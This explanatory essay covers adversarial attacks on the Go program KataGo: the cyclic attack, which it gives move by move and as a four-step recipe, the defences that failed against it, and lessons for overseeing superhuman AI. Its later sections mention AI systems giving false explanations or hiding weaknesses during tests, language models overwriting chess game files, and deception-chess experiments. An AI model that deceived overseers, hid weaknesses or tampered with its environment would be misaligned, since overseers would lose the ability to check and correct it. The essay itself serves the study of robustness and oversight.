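The adversary started with random weights and at first lost almost every game. The researchers trained it with KataGo's method, which also has the network predict details such as who will own each point at the end of the game, so it could still learn from its losses. To give it a chance of winning, they started it against weak, early versions of KataGo and moved it on to a stronger version once it won more than half its games. They later made KataGo stronger by increasing its visits.

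The adversary's network was also much smaller than KataGo's. Evaluating one position took about one forty-eighth of the computation.

### The passing trick

The researchers trained their first adversary against a version of KataGo that played without search. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board and left some stray stones in KataGo's area. KataGo passed, the adversary passed in reply, and the game ended. Human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and given KataGo the win. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, however, the stray stones still count, and an empty area that touches stones of both colours belongs to nobody. KataGo got points for its stones but not for most of its territory, while the adversary's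 corner counted in full.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. At its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, but it was one move away from losing by 86.

KataGo made a mistake when it passed, though the mistake would not cost it a game under human scoring. Some people suspected that it had passed because it was designed to play as humans do. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play, and that it had trained under variants of the rules they used.

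The trick stopped working once KataGo searched with at least 32 visits per move. Without search, even a very crude opponent could benefit from the same kind of error. An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to a program that played random legal moves and passed whenever passing would win.

The researchers then added a rule to KataGo's code that stopped it from passing while it still had a legal move outside its secure territory. Territory counted as secure if the opponent could not take it even if KataGo never answered another move. The adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this patched version. The patch had little effect on KataGo's general strength. With 2,048 visits on each side, the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original.

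But the patch caused a new problem. In a position called a seki, each player has stones that the other could capture, but whoever moves there first loses their own, so both players should leave it alone and pass. The patched KataGo wasn't allowed to pass, so it eventually played there and lost its stones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an adversary that repeatedly won this way against the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

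### The cyclic attack, move by move

The main attack came from training a new adversary against the patched KataGo. The adversary plays White and KataGo plays Black. The attack relies on a shape like a target, with a small white group in the middle, a ring of black stones around it and a loose line of white stones around the ring.

White can capture the entire black ring by filling its liberties one at a time if the ring doesn't have two eyes and can't connect to other black stones. The ring looks strong anyway because it surrounds an enemy group and has KataGo's territory nearby. Black can escape by breaking through White's outer line or capturing some of the stones in that line, but only if it acts in time.

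Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail, in which KataGo used 1,600 visits per move:

- **Moves 1 to 10.** White plays poor, unconventional moves. KataGo already estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
- **From move 20.** White builds a small, square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards, the group is dead. Elsewhere, White mostly plays near the edge and lets Black dominate the centre.
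- **From move 74.** White starts to surround the black stones around its small group. This takes more than 100 moves, and meanwhile the black stones link up into a ring. KataGo often plays elsewhere, perhaps because it is so strong in this area that White's moves don't seem to need an answer.
- **Move 189.** Black can still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. The researchers think that even someone who had played Go for a few months might find it. KataGo plays somewhere else, and from then on it can't prevent the capture.

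The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black had no chance of recovering.

In such games KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change more slowly. Anyone relying on KataGo's estimate would have learned about the danger too late, as with AlphaGo's reply to Lee Sedol's move 78.

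The adversary learned this strategy slowly. After about 220 million training steps, it was winning by trapping large groups that were short of liberties, most of them not rings, but this worked only when KataGo didn't search. Capturing rings became its usual method at around 270 million steps, though it still struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million. It then learned to set traps in which the decisive mistake came several moves before the capture, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect them.

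As the adversary got better at beating strong KataGo networks, it got worse at beating an early, weak one. The researchers think this was because the weak network, like human beginners, played many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of these moves happened to save its stones.

### Win rates and cost

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games, which were against the original KataGo without the patch.

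| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo searched almost 17,000 times as much as the adversary and would have needed over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so either percentage could be off by more than ten points. The adversary's win rate clearly fell from 97.3%, but the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance. The adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, so it wasn't relying on side effects of the patch.

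Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, about 14% of the 15,881 or more that KataGo took. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Judging by the scores, the adversary seems to rely on one capture to win. In the ten sample games at 4,096 visits on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. Wang and colleagues also looked at ten games the adversary lost and found that it had got KataGo to form a ring, or nearly a ring, in all of them. In four, it missed a chance to capture the ring.

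### Losing to beginners

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, played the cyclic adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play the adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

If the adversary were rated on its games against KataGo, its rating would be absurdly high. Under the Elo formula, winning 97.3% of games implies a lead of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with only 512 visits, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. The adversary beat KataGo with eight times as many visits, so its rating would be above 5,100.

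The gap between that figure and a novice's rank is the non-transitivity the researchers were looking for. It is strong evidence that the adversary exploited a particular weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go.

The test against people was slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search used KataGo's network to predict the human players' moves. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the attack also transferred poorly between some versions of KataGo, but they didn't test this by training an adversary to beat human novices.

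The result also counts against two reasons for expecting self-play to produce a program without such weaknesses. The first is that an idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy no opponent can exploit, but real training stops far short of that ideal. The second is an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A is more likely to beat C. KataGo is far above human strength, yet it still loses to a very weak player.

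### Measuring the worst case

Researchers call the general quantity exploitability. For a fixed program, it is

the best average result any opponent can get against the program − the average result when both sides play perfectly

If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, two perfect players would each average 0. The adversary averaged 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 against KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo's exploitability at that setting, meaning the average score the best possible opponent would get against it, is therefore at least about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because Go has too many positions to find that opponent.

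In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar way to estimate exploitability. Earlier estimates came mostly from poker and depended on rules of thumb specific to that game. The new method trains an opponent for any game, using AlphaZero's approach with the victim's own network predicting the victim's moves. In Go, the trained opponent beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the copy played without search and in 65% when the copy used 800 visits.

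The second figure is more impressive the stronger the copy was, but nobody outside DeepMind could test it. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by comparing it with three opponents whose level is better known. The estimates ranged from somewhere in the world's top 300 to slightly better than Lee Sedol. KataGo, the program they attacked, was much stronger than any human, so their result is better evidence that a superhuman program can have a weakness this large. But Timbers and colleagues had attacked a separately trained program, which makes it less likely that KataGo was an exception.

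### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues then ran the cyclic adversary, with no further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than those of the program it was playing.

Still, a player at novice level should never win such games. A member of the team calculated in an online reply that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top human would rank among the top 250 players. He added that the wins came from the same cyclic attack.

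The clearest evidence that the weakness is general is that a person could exploit it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. It was the strongest program available there at the time. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

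Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 nine handicap stones. If the first stone is worth about 7 points and each further one about 14, the handicap was worth roughly 119 points on a board with 361. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with this handicap would beat any opponent virtually every time. At move 141, Pelrine's line around the ring had many gaps and KataGo could easily have saved itself, but it did not, and it resigned after 227 moves.

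*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, turns the method into a recipe:

1. Make a small group inside the program's territory, with just enough room to live.
2. Let the program surround it, and loosely surround the program's stones in turn.
3. Start filling the liberties of the ring, even if counting suggests that you will lose the race.
4. Ignore the program's moves elsewhere unless they really need an answer, and finish the capture.

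The attack is easy to describe but harder to carry out. The attacker has to keep the ring from breaking out and hold enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game. According to the post, most readers probably couldn't do it, and Pelrine plays at about the level of an international master in chess. So the human attackers were not beginners, although they were much weaker than the programs they beat. Others have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

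### Who found the weakness

Many amateurs and professionals had used KataGo for years to practise and analyze their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness. Players knew of other weaknesses, including trouble with ladders and with a complicated corner sequence called the Flying Dagger, but developers had already added countermeasures for those.

Ordinary use was unlikely to reveal the cyclic attack. Wu, KataGo's creator, estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons appear in fewer than one game in 1,000. A player would also have to keep attacking a ring after KataGo rated the game as lost, and few people using KataGo to learn good moves would do that.

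The researchers also tried simple programs that filled the edges of the board, played in a spiral, mirrored KataGo's moves or played at random. None had much success once KataGo used four visits per move.

A trained program found the cyclic attack by playing about a million games. People then had to notice what its wins had in common, put the idea into words and apply it in new positions. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves in a similar way, but here people learned how to beat a superhuman program. Their understanding was also easier to check, because a player who had misunderstood the idea would lose.

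One commenter on the LessWrong post thought it misleading to credit humans with the victory, because their strategy came from KataGo-style training with a large amount of computation. The poster replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers, and that a player who wins using a computer's refutation of Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening has still beaten Carlsen. The commenter was less sure about a player who had first queried a simulation of Carlsen millions of times.

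The better argument is that nobody can memorise the replies to every possible game, so the attacker has to learn a general idea and work out how to use it on the board, as people normally do when learning Go. Pelrine plainly did this. But a machine discovered the idea, and his wins don't show that people could have found it on their own. Several years of human play suggest that they would not have found it soon.

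### Whether "superhuman" still fits

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes one side of the dispute. It argues that match results determine who is better, wherever the winner's knowledge came from, so if a strong amateur can reliably beat the best programs, those programs are not better than humans at Go.

Several people who replied disagreed. One described KataGo at 100,000 visits as strongly superhuman unless its opponent knows about the weakness. A professional who doesn't know about it, or chooses not to use it, will still lose almost every game. Others objected to an earlier version of the post that called Go "unsolved". In game theory, a game is solved when someone has worked out its result under perfect play. Nobody had claimed that for Go, so Pelrine's wins couldn't make it "unsolved".

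Ratings can't settle the disagreement. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo passes the best humans at around 128 visits, but the estimate compares KataGo with other programs and assumes that strength is transitive, which their adversary disproves. The best direct evidence is ELF OpenGo's record of 20 wins and no losses against four of the world's top 30 professionals, but they played those games before anyone knew about the attack.

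KataGo is still superhuman in the sense that it beats the best humans in ordinary play. But ordinary play depends on what opponents know. If every professional learned the cyclic attack and used it in serious games, a program that couldn't handle it would no longer be superhuman. KataGo's developers began training it on cyclic positions in December 2022.

### Finding errors without playing better

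Training an adversary requires a copy of the victim and a great deal of computation, and it relies on the game's rules to determine who won. Another method, which needs less computation, is to look for contradictions in a program's answers. People may be unable to tell whether a superhuman program has evaluated a position correctly, but they can often tell that two positions should get the same evaluation. If the program evaluates them differently, at least one evaluation is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) and found a chess program that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions.

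Most Go positions have eight equivalent versions, which come from rotating and reflecting the board. A program should give all eight the same evaluation, and someone who knows only the rules could check whether it does on thousands of positions.

Estimates can also contradict one another over the course of a game. If a program's estimates are accurate, it wins 99% of the games in which it estimates a 99% chance of winning. Its estimate can later fall to 1% in at most about one in 99 of those games, because it loses nearly all the games where that happens. KataGo's estimate collapsed from above 99% in most of its games against the adversary. An observer could have concluded from a handful of those games that the estimates were unreliable, without knowing which moves were bad.

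Consistency checks can miss errors that a program makes consistently. If KataGo misjudges a ring in one corner, it may well misjudge the same ring in all eight versions of the board. Wang and colleagues built a pair of positions that exposes this error. Changing the colours of two stones breaks the ring but leaves the score, the safety of every group and the best next moves unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. But the researchers already knew that rings were the problem when they chose those stones, and they needed a good understanding of Go to be sure the change didn't matter.

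## Why the weakness exists and why the defences failed

KataGo lost to the cyclic attack even though it had trained for years by playing against itself. Many people expected self-play to remove weaknesses this large, but the mathematical results behind that expectation apply to a kind of self-play that no Go program uses.

### Self-play in theory and in practice

The oldest idealised version that Wang and colleagues cite is fictitious play, from 1951. Two players play a game repeatedly, and each time both choose the best reply to the average of the other's past play. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, these averages approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

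In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. To reach it through self-play, a player must average over its past strategies. A player that trained only against its latest copy would learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again, and an opponent who knew its current choice could always beat it.

Go programs depart from this ideal in several ways. They can't calculate the best possible reply, so each round of training only moves the network a little towards the choices of its own search. They also learn mainly from recent games. KataGo trains on a sliding window of its latest data, which by its developers' formula would hold about 34 million of the first billion training examples, or 3%.

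The most important departure is that the opponent has the same habits and blind spots. Suppose Black has a ring of stones that White could capture with accurate play, but the network gives Black a 99% chance of winning. White uses the same network, so its search finds no benefit in attacking the ring, and White plays elsewhere. The ring survives, Black wins, and the result enters the training data as evidence that 99% was about right. A game's result can correct a wrong estimate only if a player makes the moves that expose the error. Random noise in the search might produce one move of the attack, but it is unlikely to produce the dozens needed.

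### What the network gets wrong about rings

This explains how an error could survive self-play, but not why the error involves rings. David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered a theory in a comment on the LessWrong post about Pelrine's wins (previously titled *Go has been un-solved*). He suggested that the network counts liberties with a simple method that passes information from stone to stone along a group, a little further in each layer.

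Suppose the network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's own liberties along the way. This gives the right total for a line of stones, but in a ring the same liberties come back around and the network counts them twice, which makes the ring look safer than it is. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they appear constantly and a few layers can take in the whole shape. The simple method almost always works because large, vulnerable rings are very rare.

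Wu describes a second shortcut of this kind in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview. Players often judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false, so the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it in. But a group that loops round on itself can live with two eyes that look false by this rule. This shape, called a two-headed dragon, confuses people too until someone explains it.

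There is good evidence that the ring itself misleads KataGo. In another comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reports editing many of the positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring, the misjudgement often disappeared, even if he kept the small group inside surrounded and preserved the other tactical features. KataGo also solved similar life-and-death problems that had no large ring. These tests don't show that double counting is the mechanism.

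Wang and colleagues looked inside the network for one. They took a position with a ring and changed a single stone to break it, then compared the network's activations on the two boards. KataGo's network arranges its activations in channels, each with one number for every point on the board. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26.

The researchers then gave the ring position to a later version of KataGo that had trained on cyclic attacks. The same few channels differed from those in the original network, in much the same way as when the researchers broke the ring. The training seems to have altered a specific part of the computation. But the researchers didn't adjust those channels directly to see whether KataGo would save its stones, so the changes could be a consequence of the network's evaluation rather than its cause.

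Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a more general cause of such failures: networks represent more features than they can keep separate, so an attacker can make the features interfere. Their experiments use toy models and an image classifier, so they offer no direct evidence about Go.

### What would count as a successful defence

Five researchers, four of whom had worked on the original attack, then tried to remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) explains why Go should be one of the easiest places to succeed. The programs are already far better than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and there is no fundamental conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit. The defenders also knew which attack they had to stop, and people can explain that attack to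 a novice.

The researchers' standards for judging each defence included how much computation it takes to train a winning adversary and how quickly the program overcomes an attack when it gets more visits per move. As a benchmark, they measured how much extra visits help the program against a copy of itself whose visits stay fixed.

A program fails the last standard if a human of ordinary skill, choosing some of the moves in its place, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result without hindsight. An imagined onlooker who knows everything about the game decides which moves the human takes over. Losing to an opponent who is simply stronger at Go wouldn't make a program fail, because the human would lose as well.

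None of the defended programs passed. In the cyclic attacks the researchers illustrate, a person can save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which has few liberties and cannot be defended. The researchers estimate that an amateur would get this right almost every time.

### Training on attack positions

Wu introduced the first defence himself in December 2022, when he began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from handwritten positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Copies of KataGo never attack each other's rings in ordinary self-play, so these games start with the ring half surrounded and the program learns from the result. Go players online sent in other versions of the attack, and the share of games starting from special positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

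The defence worked against the adversary that had inspired it. By May 2023, that adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits, and 119 of 2,050 at a single visit.

Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the new networks, and it recovered to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. Tseng and colleagues also beat later networks that had more than twice as much of the defensive training. In their summary, retraining raises the adversary's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computation that went into the defended program. They don't say how many visits the 92% refers to, and the win rates they report at high visit counts are lower. Against the network of May 2024, a retrained adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its rings were larger and more elongated than the original ones.

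A different adversary found a weakness that had nothing to do with rings. To encourage it to explore, the researchers started it from an early version of the original adversary that hadn't yet learned the cyclic attack. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network after training with 6% of that network's computation. The network played at 512 visits, well above the 64 that the researchers consider enough for superhuman play.

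They call it the gift attack, because KataGo gives away two stones for no reason:

1. KataGo adds a stone next to one that is already in danger, which puts both at risk.
2. The adversary captures the two stones by playing one of its own.
3. KataGo now needs to capture that one stone, but doing so would recreate the position from before the gift, so the rules forbid it.
4. The adversary uses the delay to bring one of its dead groups back to life.

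KataGo had trained under the rule against repetition, and its network's input marks every point where the rule forbids a move. Even without the rule, KataGo would have gained nothing by giving the stones away, and a human would keep them. Extra search helps KataGo more against the gift attack than against the cyclic attacks, so the gift attack is less serious in practice. But it shows that a defence aimed at cyclic attacks leaves other errors in place.

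### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Handwritten positions can cover only the attacks that people have thought of. Tseng and colleagues' second defence automated the search for attacks. They trained KataGo against the original adversary, trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Whenever KataGo was being trained, 18% of its games were against the latest adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play.

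At 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary in its training. It rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play very poor Go.

The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the final version of KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% as much computation as training KataGo, if KataGo's total includes the computation used for all the earlier adversaries.

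The adversaries were finding new versions of the attack faster than KataGo learned to deal with the attack in general. The results mostly rule out the possibility that KataGo was forgetting old attacks as it learned to stop new ones. With 16 or more visits, each version of KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and its training data still included games against them.

The researchers also trained an adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of KataGo's computation. It too captured rings, often after leaving many of its own stones open to capture on the next move. In one of these games, KataGo could have taken any of several groups but filled its own last liberty instead.

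The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended KataGo that the process started from won 66% of its games against the final version, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Wu had kept his own share of attack positions small partly to avoid losing strength in this way.

### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

Besides learning through self-play, the vulnerable programs KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, in which a layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. The closed programs FineArt and Golaxy, which were also vulnerable, probably do too. If Wu's theory is right, this design might encourage the faulty method of counting. Wu had already added a component to KataGo that gathers information from the whole board within a single layer, but it didn't prevent the error.

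The third defence was to train a Go program from scratch with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because each layer of a transformer lets every part of the board exchange information with every other part. The program was slower to train than a convolutional one and weaker for the same amount of computation per move. The researchers rated it at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, which the project's page *Vision transformer* calls "just shy of superhuman". It won two of three games against professionals.

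The original adversary, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards, and a human expert could carry out the attack against it.

This is strong evidence that convolutional networks are not the only cause, but weaker evidence that design makes no difference. The transformer had only 563 days of training on one graphics processor, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one would avoid the problem. They also cite a concurrent study in which a network combining both designs did better on a set of cyclic positions, though it still made mistakes.

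The result doesn't refute the rest of Wu's theory either. A transformer could learn the same shortcut, since the shortcut gives the right answer in nearly every game that either kind of network trains on. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, but their experiments can't separate it from a general tendency of neural networks to learn rules that usually, but not always, work. Both may contribute, with the network learning a shortcut and self-play failing to correct it. One way to find out would be to train a strong Go program against a varied population of opponents and then attack it, but nobody has yet reported doing this.

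### What the new attacks cost

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences fail to generalise. A person would see the successful attacks as minor variations on one idea. The ring may be longer or the group inside it smaller, but the danger and the remedy are the same. KataGo learned to handle the variations it had trained on but still lost to new ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the attacker has the advantage.

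Their figures also contain evidence for the opposing view. The table covers the cyclic attacks that still won a large share of games at 4,096 visits. It gives training time in days on one graphics processor, including training for any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

| KataGo network | Cost of training the adversary | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more visits |
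|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 2,223 days | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 3,378 days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 4,476 days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 3,671 days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of defence | 7,337 days | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

Every adversary in the table that beat a defended network took 1.5 to 3.3 times as much training as the original, and won less often. Two others needed less training than the original: the gift adversary took 1,865 days, and the separately trained one from the nine-round experiment took 1,401. Both won most of their games at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more. The defences therefore gave some protection, mainly at high visit counts. Because each adversary had a different amount and style of training, the win rates against successive KataGo networks can't be used to judge whether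 the defence was getting stronger or weaker. But after about a year and a half of training on attack positions, the win rate was still not close to zero.

Search made a bigger difference in the nine-round experiment. The separately trained adversary learned to beat the defended KataGo at 256 visits after about 500 days of computation, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended version. But it needed slightly more than four times as much computation to win at 1,024 visits, and it then stalled, winning only 4% of games at 4,096, whereas the original adversary had moved up to high visit counts quickly. A defence can therefore make a program much harder to beat when it searches a lot, even if the program remains easy to beat when it searches little.

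Wang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that with far more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might take too much computation to be practical. That remains possible. The main obstacle is the computation needed to find attacks to train on. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, so more efficient ways of generating varied attacks would help the defender most.

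In all of these experiments, KataGo also stays fixed while the adversary trains against it. A program that kept learning during the attack might do better. Wu does this slowly, by adding new attacks to KataGo's training when people find them. In February 2024 he added the gift attack and one of the new cyclic attacks. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network came after that update.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

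The May 2024 network appears to be the latest that anyone has tested with a newly trained adversary, and KataGo has changed a good deal since then. Its public training run was still going in May 2026, when the notes for version 1.16.5, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, included a request for users' spare computing power. By early August the project had also released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that these analyse games significantly better at nearly the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. AI Sensei sells this analysis, and its report gives no results for cyclic positions.

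Wu says in the Go Magic interview that the weakness is still an unsolved research problem. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because people have added so many examples. But a fight between groups can involve shared and unshared liberties, eyes of different sizes, ko, and sometimes three or four groups at once. Wu expects that some combination of these with a large enough ring will still defeat the network. The interview is undated, and the interviewer places the attack research only a year or two in the past, so Wu was probably speaking before the transformer networks came out.

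KataGo could judge most ring positions correctly and still lose most games to an adversary. If it misjudged only one in 1,000, a player who used it for analysis might never notice, but an adversary could learn over millions of games to reach the positions it misjudges.

Tseng and colleagues' transformer is a poor guide to how well the new networks would resist attack, because its training took the equivalent of only 563 days on one graphics processor, compared with more than 41,000 days for the KataGo network of May 2024. Testing their resistance would require a new attack on one of them. The cyclic adversaries that beat KataGo's public networks of 2023 and 2024 each took the equivalent of roughly ten years on a single processor to train.

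## How board games differ from the problems a general superintelligence would face

People have followed, learned from and beaten superhuman game-playing programs under unusually convenient conditions. Those conditions might not hold for a general superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than people at nearly every mental task. The results from games look too hopeful where people had help that they would lack against such a system, but too bleak where the rules or setting of the game denied them help they would otherwise have.

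### A complete list of legal moves

Games make a system that outperforms us look easier to follow than it would be elsewhere, because the possible moves are known in advance. A Go player who can't guess a program's next move still knows that it will pass or put one stone on an empty point. Even AlphaGo's move 37 was one of about 325 possibilities. Outside a game, nobody has a complete list of what a capable system could do, and people may not realise an action was possible until the system has taken it. This can happen even in chess if the player has access to the computer running the match. Fortune (2025) reports that some language models playing against Stockfish used the engine to choose their own moves or overwrote the game's files.

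In one respect, games understate people's chances of exploiting a system that outperforms them, because the rules restrict people too. Lee Sedol couldn't bring in allies or switch AlphaGo off, and KataGo's attackers could make only legal moves. Outside a game, someone trying to exploit a system could also target its computers, its power supply or the people who run it.

### A board that hides nothing

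Both players in Go see every stone, so a professional puzzled by AlphaGo's move 37 lacked only the judgement to evaluate it. A general system might act on information that people don't have. Suppose it advises a company to drop a reliable supplier because shipping records suggest that the supplier is about to go bankrupt. A manager who hasn't seen the records can't tell whether the advice is clever or mistaken, and can't learn from it how to spot the next such case. Judging from games would therefore lead us to overestimate how well people could follow a general system's decisions and learn from them.

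Hidden information could help an attacker, though. The cyclic attack had to work with every stone visible to KataGo. Outside a game, people could conceal their preparations, but so could the system. Hidden information also makes results depend more on luck, so the weaker side should win more often than it does in Go.

### Results that anyone can check

The rules of Go determine who won, and a program can play another game in minutes. If a strange new opening wins 55% of 400 games between equal players, the result is two standard errors above an even score. That is fairly good evidence that the opening works, even if nobody understands why. Commentators came to accept move 37 in a similar way.

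A government that adopts an AI system's economic plan gets one result, perhaps ten years later, and many other things will have affected that result. If the plan looks strange, the government can't try it 400 times to find out whether it is brilliant. Evidence from games therefore overstates how well people could check an explanation, know whether they had learned something useful, and tell whether they had found a real weakness on problems like this.

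But the same difficulty might limit the system. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman by learning from millions of exact results. A system that has to learn from slow or disputed results may gain a smaller lead over people, so we could overestimate the gap by studying games.

### Endless rematches against the same opponent

The adversary that found the cyclic attack could lose as many games as it needed to. Its losses used only computing time, because KataGo kept no record of them and didn't change its play.

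Someone whose attack on a general system failed might not get a second chance. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) warn that software developers usually find many errors after a program is running. They argue that this would be disastrous if an AI system took control before anyone had corrected its goals. Results from games give far too much hope of exploiting a system in that situation.

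Board games are a better guide for developers who test a system before releasing it. A developer has a copy of the system, can stop it from changing and can run it as often as the budget allows. Outsiders might practise on a similar system, much as the cyclic adversary trained against KataGo and then beat Leela Zero in a few games. But such practice helps only if the system behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere.

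### A program with no reason to mislead

KataGo's estimate of who is winning can be badly wrong, but KataGo has nothing to gain by falsifying it and no information that anyone is studying it. Researchers who showed AlphaZero's lines of play to grandmasters could likewise assume that these were the lines it really preferred. A general system might have something to gain by giving a false explanation, teaching a bad idea or hiding a weakness during a test. If it does, results from games overstate how well people could understand its decisions, learn from it and find its weaknesses.

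Kim and colleagues accept that their proposal for teaching through conversation relies on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could leave important behaviour out of its explanations, so they think examining its internals directly may be safer when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while altering parts of its network. A lying model would then have to keep its story consistent with the effects of each change.

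Miller and colleagues proposed using chess to study dishonest advice. A player would receive suggestions from a program that was either friendly or trying to make the player lose. Both programs would be far stronger than the player, who would know the chance of getting each one but not which one they had. The hostile program would be likely enough that ignoring all advice worked better than following all of it. The experiment would show whether a player could do better than ignoring everything, for example by following only advice that made sense.

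The analysis suggests that giving harmful advice is a separate skill from playing chess. A hostile adviser that recommends obvious blunders soon loses its influence, so it has to recommend moves that look good to the particular player but turn out badly later. To do this well, Stockfish would have to learn about human psychology, because knowing chess isn't enough to predict how a move will look to a person. A general superintelligence would presumably know about both.

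Volunteers on LessWrong tried a similar arrangement with people as the advisers in 2023, after a suggestion by Yudkowsky. *Deception Chess*, by the organiser, Zane, describes the first game. A player called Alex faced the program Komodo 12 with advice from three stronger players, knowing that two of them would be lying but not which two. Zane very roughly estimated Alex's rating at 800–900, the advisers' at 1500–1600 and Komodo's at 1200–1300.

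Zane, the honest adviser, made a serious mistake at move 21 by recommending a queen move that looked strong. Aphyer, one of the dishonest advisers, also thought the move was good, and so argued against it by making up a worry that the queen would be trapped. Alex believed Aphyer. Later computer analysis showed that the queen could have been trapped, so the lie saved Alex from a potentially losing blunder. Near the end, Zane recommended a sacrifice to simplify a winning position, but Alex chose another move because sacrifices looked suspicious.

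Alex won the game but still thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer was the honest adviser. Alex had focused on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. By Zane's ratings, a player of Alex's strength would normally score about one point in 11 games against Komodo, so the win is some evidence that advice can help even when most of it comes from liars. But Komodo played badly, and Aphyer was still building trust when the game was effectively over. Aphyer thought 15 more moves would probably have been enough to sabotage Alex.

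The player lost the second game. He was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. He correctly suspected one liar and, once he learned that there were two, identified the other with 90% confidence, but by then he had already lost. Short of time, he had followed a liar's advice to capture a rook, although the honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder. He had also misunderstood chess notation earlier in the game. Some readers thought this misunderstanding spoiled the experiment, while another replied that people relying on AI advice will be confused about basic things too.

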